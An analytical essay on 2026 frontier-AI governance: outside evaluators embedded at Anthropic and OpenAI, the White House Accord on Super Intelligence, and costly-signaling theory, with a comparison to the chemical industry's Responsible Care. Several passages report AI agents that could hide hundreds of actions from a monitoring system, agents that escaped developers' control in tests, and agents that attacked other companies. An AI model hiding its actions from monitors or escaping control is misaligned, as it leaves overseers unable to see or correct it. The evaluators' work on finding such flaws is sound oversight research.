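On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). He wanted every frontier developer to give such a team "employee-like" access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman replied the same day that this was a good idea and that OpenAI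 would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

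On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Group | What it examines | What it gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI must confirm anything learned from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
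| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records of training, tests and monitoring | Covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and safety case documents | Cannot publish results on models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

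These details come mostly from the companies' announcements, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI admitted that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, this time of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope.

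### Copying, conviction or pressure?

Altman's promise looks copied from Amodei's. He made it within a day, in much the same words, and before OpenAI had settled terms with the groups it would later invite. But OpenAI did not get the idea of embedding evaluators from Amodei's essay. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

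So by September OpenAI had probably seen for itself that outsiders could find flaws its staff had missed. That is a good reason to invite more of them, and it counts as learning. Altman's promise was new in offering broader access. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff had accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' OpenAI-issued devices never left the building.

The November terms fell well short of that promise. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to" what employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise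 "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves assessment team members and chooses which staff they can talk to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own account confirms that OpenAI had to approve its team. Anthropic and OpenAI also each chose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

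Government pressure probably explains the November agreements better than it explains Altman's promise. OpenAI wrote that the agreements "also support our commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies signed this voluntary accord on 29 September, more than two weeks after Altman's promise, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note in *AISN #83* (2026). The Accord therefore cannot have prompted the promise. But by November OpenAI could point to a commitment that included independent assessments but not employee-like access, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the Accord and left out Altman's pledge.

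OpenAI announced the agreements on the day California sued it. The suit cannot have caused them, because Transluce's announcement is dated three days earlier, but the state had been investigating OpenAI since September. Before either chief executive made a promise, the attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI an obvious need to reassure people.

Competition also played a part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he spreads Anthropic's practices by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in that practice. DiMaggio and Powell rightly treat competition separately from imitation, because a company that matches a rival's offer to keep its researchers knows exactly why it is doing so. Amodei naturally likes an account in which his company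 raises everyone's standards. He now also wants American law to require embedded evaluators, which would force companies to adopt a practice that had spread by example.

### The evaluators' own influence

The two companies' arrangements are alike partly because of the evaluators. METR negotiated with both, and on 14 October it published the conditions it wanted from any developer, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Transluce plans to use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to report the conditions it worked under.

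This is the professional channel that DiMaggio and Powell described, and it existed before Amodei's essay. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing group AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and set out four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of limited length to continuous verification. Judged by duration alone, Transluce's six weeks are near the bottom of that scale, and the permanent team Amodei promised would be closer to the top. OpenAI had published its own advice in May 2026, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, hoping to inform emerging standards.

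Evaluators have won some real changes to the terms for publishing their findings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Under the November terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

### Is the inspection a ceremony?

Embedded evaluators could expose decoupling, since Amodei wanted them to check whether a company does what it says it does. None of OpenAI's four assessments is meant to check this, as thezvi points out. Meyer and Rowan would expect an organization whose policies and work had drifted apart to let inspectors in but keep them from checking whether the two matched.

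The agreements are still more than symbolic. METR will examine records of an actual training run rather than a description of one, and can set its own priorities in doing so. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board committee that oversees safety, and will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. The follow-up planned for early 2027 is a better test because OpenAI and Transluce intend it to cover how evaluation results inform release decisions, where a gap between policy and practice would do the most harm.

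### Similar companies with the same problem

Frontier developers train similar models with similar methods, so they could reach the same policies without copying one another. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each could not rule out through testing that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon. All three reported adding stronger safeguards, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

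The same reply works fairly well for embedded evaluators. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had lost control of agents during tests, and neither could expect outsiders to take its word that it had fixed the problem. The solution also had precedents outside AI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

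A shared problem explains why both companies wanted evaluators, but not why Altman promised them within a day of Amodei doing so, or why he promised more access than OpenAI later gave. Someone working out a solution independently would probably have decided what was practical before promising it.

The explanations are easier to separate for companies in a different position, such as Nvidia. It signed the Accord, but it mainly sells chips and has less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to prove that its own models are under control. Reuters reported that the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor, so if Nvidia hires one, it is doing what it told the government it would do. If it also brings in a resident team with "employee-like access", copying will be the more likely reason.

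## Are companies signaling to governments, customers and investors?

Developers openly want their safety work to win trust. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which makes every company responsible for developing AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Wanting trust does not make a company insincere, since one that tests carefully has good reason to let people know. But careless companies want trust too, and outsiders who hear only promises cannot tell which companies are careful.

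### An example in invented numbers

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder tests its models thoroughly and fixes the problems it finds, and Birch does not. A group of banks wants to buy from a careful developer but cannot see inside either company, so it assumes each has a 50% chance of being careful. Either developer would gain $50 million in extra sales by convincing the banks that it is careful.

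| Action | Cost to Alder | Cost to Birch | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a pledge to test | $1 million | $1 million | Both |
| Run its own tests and publish a summary | $5 million | $20 million | Both |
| Let outsiders test the model and publish what they find | $10 million | $80 million | Alder |

Both developers sign the pledge, and the banks still give each an even chance of being the careful one. Neither gains sales by signing, but neither dares to refuse alone. The summary costs Birch more because it must set up tests that Alder already has. Birch still comes out ahead if the banks believe the summary, and it can leave out the worst results. Outside testers would find faults that take Birch months to fix, so Birch would spend $80 million to win $50 million if it invited them. Only Alder invites them, so the banks now know that it is the careful developer.

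The result depends on the price of a gentle test and the value of the banks' business. If Birch can pay a friendly tester $20 million for a gentle test, it will, and the banks will learn nothing from outside testing. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. If the banks' business is instead worth $100 million, Birch will accept the real test and fix its model's faults. The banks will no longer learn which developer was careful all along, but they will get safer models from both.

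### What pledges, cards, access and delays cost

Political scientists study the same problem between states, where a failure to send a credible signal can end in war, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down, and it describes four kinds of cost:

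- **tying hands**: making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that is embarrassing or expensive to break;
- **sunk costs**: paying at the start, for example for testing facilities;
- **installment costs**: continuing to pay later, for example by allowing regular verification;
- **reducible costs**: paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret.

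Pledges are the cheapest signal because they cost a company little unless it is caught breaking them. Suppose a company, Birch, signs a pledge, skips the tests and would lose $300 million if exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, its expected loss is $30 million, less than the sales it hopes to win by signing. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss is $75 million, more than those sales, and Birch does better not to sign. The White House never set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so the chance of exposure was probably low.

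System cards carry more risk for a company, because it has to publish bad results or leave a gap that readers may notice. But the developer chooses most of the tests and decides how to describe the results. A card can also advertise the model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a 244-page card for a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to *The Deferral Trap*. Readers learned that the model was dangerous, but also that Anthropic had built something exceptionally capable. A careless developer with an equally capable model might gladly publish the same information.

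Access agreements are closer to the outside test that Birch refused, since a government institute can find what the developer missed. Officials learn more from them than customers or investors do, because the institutes cannot stop a release and the American one has stopped publishing its reviews. A developer with a bad result may therefore lose little by signing.

Delaying a release is usually the most expensive signal. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back the first Claude until another company had released a similar product, and classed the delay as an installment cost. One of the paper's authors, Helen Toner, was then on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

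It is hard for outsiders to tell why a company has delayed a release. A month without sales costs a careful company about as much as a careless one, but the careful company accepts the loss because it also cares about avoiding harm. A careless company may also delay because its product is unfinished. OpenAI gave up more than most companies when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

If a signal is mainly marketing, a company should drop it once it costs more than it earns. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, believes this happened when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes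 and too little about everyday harm from chatbots. Competition had become fiercer and Washington less interested in safety, which fits both her explanation and Anthropic's own argument that pausing alone would achieve little.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary promises. Its reputation suffered after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets, so a company had to reduce its waste, but not by any particular amount. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet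 glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, and the association did not require outside checks and had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic release reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

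Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known or more polluting than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the program made members worse, but more confident that it did not speed up their improvement. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and they suggest that the program may have turned public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

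King and Lenox describe such a program as a possible "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. The pledge in the earlier example was worth the same to both developers, but the chemical industry's program was probably worth more to dirtier companies, which were more likely to need protection from lawsuits and campaigners. If so, signing could even be weak evidence that a company was dirtier.

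King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies police one another. The institute has twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders".

Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few, but no American federal regulator does the Commission's job for AI. The chemical study could not be repeated on AI developers either, because the factories had to report the same figures whether or not they had joined, whereas Wang and colleagues could score AI companies only on what those companies chose to publish.

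### Promises under threat

A company may also promise to test because it expects the government to impose something worse otherwise. Suppose officials threaten Alder and Birch with a rule that would cost each of them $200 million unless both let outsiders test their models. Birch will now pay the $80 million it refused to pay to win the banks' business. Its promise shows that it takes the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence that Birch is careful.

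If companies make promises mainly to head off regulation, those promises should get stronger when regulation looks likely and weaker when it does not. Nash, who studied environmental codes like Responsible Care, found that trade associations adopt them only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The threat of regulation also tempts companies to free-ride, because if a few companies' promises are enough to stop a rule, the others benefit without promising anything. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this temptation among the main challenges to self-regulation.

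The 2023 White House commitments fit this account fairly well. The September fact sheet, as copied on Longterm Wiki, describes the companies as taking steps "now" while the administration "moves urgently on regulatory action". If the companies hoped to prevent new rules, they failed, though the executive order that followed built on their promises.

The evidence after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 is mixed. Most of the existing safety frameworks came out that year, which would be unexpected if the threat of regulation was receding, although several companies also had the Seoul deadline to meet. Developers then loosened their pledges to pause, which would be expected if the threat was receding. The threat never went away entirely, because Europe and California were still writing rules.

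Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much pressure the June 2026 executive order puts on developers. Conner considers its review voluntary in name only, but Just Security argues that a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Both could be right about different companies. Anthropic, which has already had two models taken off the market, can hardly refuse a review, while a developer with no federal contracts and few American customers probably could.

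### The White House Accord

The Accord is one page long. Under it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
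4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Alex Karp of Palantir attended but did not sign. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

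AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the large developers, says the Accord's 308-word text names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. It also argues that every signatory already had all four layers. O'Brien and Miller made much the same complaint about the first White House commitments in 2023. The Accord's signatories have since at least set a deadline for hiring auditors.

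President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with foreign investors objects that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they promise to hold regular meetings. The former official overlooks a firmer sentence at the end, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The commitment is real but vague, because the text does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls", as Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI law, pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

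Like the pledge that Alder and Birch both signed, the Accord gives people no way to tell a careful signatory from a careless one, although Zuckerberg wrote that it should give them more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and xAI, which had one of the worst, both signed it.

Meta had been more reluctant to make an enforceable promise, and refused to sign the safety chapter of Europe's Code of Practice. Signing it brings a means of enforcement, as thezvi pointed out in *The Week in AI Governance*. Companies that sign only commitments without consequences would behave this way, but Meta gave other reasons, and xAI, which has a worse record on testing, did sign the chapter.

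The administration was not threatening new rules in September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Pressure came from other sources, including the Federal Trade Commission's investigation, California's inquiry into OpenAI and public alarm about agents that had attacked other companies. The Accord also let the White House signal that it was responding without passing a law.

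### When testing was about to become law

Companies that test mainly to impress governments, customers and investors should dislike a law that requires testing, because testing would no longer set them apart. Companies that believe they have an obligation to test should not much mind such a law, especially if it also restrains careless rivals. In practice, companies' positions have depended heavily on the details of each bill.

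California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess a model before releasing it, submit to outside audits and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticized any of its provisions, and that the bill would require developers to do what they had already promised. Meta objected mainly that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models.

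Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had happened. After lawmakers made many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although his company, xAI, later had one of the weaker records on testing. He had worried publicly about AI for years, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time.

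In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder bill that became law, but said it would prefer federal rules. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed Europe's code or an agreement with a federal agency such as the US institute. This request is unusually direct evidence that a voluntary signature can have regulatory value. Brockman personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wanted a single national standard and campaigned in New York against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

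By September 2026 the largest developers were asking for binding rules. According to AI Central, Amodei wanted the law to require openness and outside audits of every American frontier company, and OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. AI Central makes the same argument about the Accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", because the six signatories already have the required staff and committees, while smaller developers would have to create them.

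The argument that large developers support regulation to keep out smaller rivals is weaker for the state laws. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with high revenues, so small rivals would avoid most of the cost. The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have burdened mainly companies of their own size.

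A better explanation is that developers accept laws that let them write their own frameworks and resist laws that let a state decide beforehand whether their precautions are good enough. That could be self-interest, but someone who firmly believes in testing could also doubt that a state attorney general can judge it. Calls for a federal law are less revealing, because companies risked little by making them while the administration was repeatedly rejecting broad legislation. Anthropic took more of a risk in endorsing SB 53, which Newsom signed three weeks later.

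### Can a promise made for show still bind?

A company that makes a promise to impress people gives them grounds to complain if it breaks that promise. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, changed in this way. The trade magazine Chemical Processing says the program may have started as a defense against "an avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal, but notes that it later gained mandatory compliance and audits. In 2002, responding to a new study by Lenox, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders now verified a mandatory security program. Those changes came more than ten years after the program started.

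In AI the complaints have come faster. California is using OpenAI's assurances about safe testing against it in court. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers for possibly deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. Former employees have challenged Altman by quoting his promise to give evaluators access. Each of these makes exposure more likely, and in the example the chance of exposure determined whether it made sense for a careless company to sign.

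Companies can respond by promising less. Their lawyers have a reason to prefer words like "believe" and "should" because they fear lawsuits, and a company can openly withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Promises constrain companies most when outsiders can see whether they have been kept. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, and at the end of 2026 anyone will be able to ask whether each signatory of the Accord has hired its auditor. Few outsiders could say whether a signatory's internal controls are "robust".
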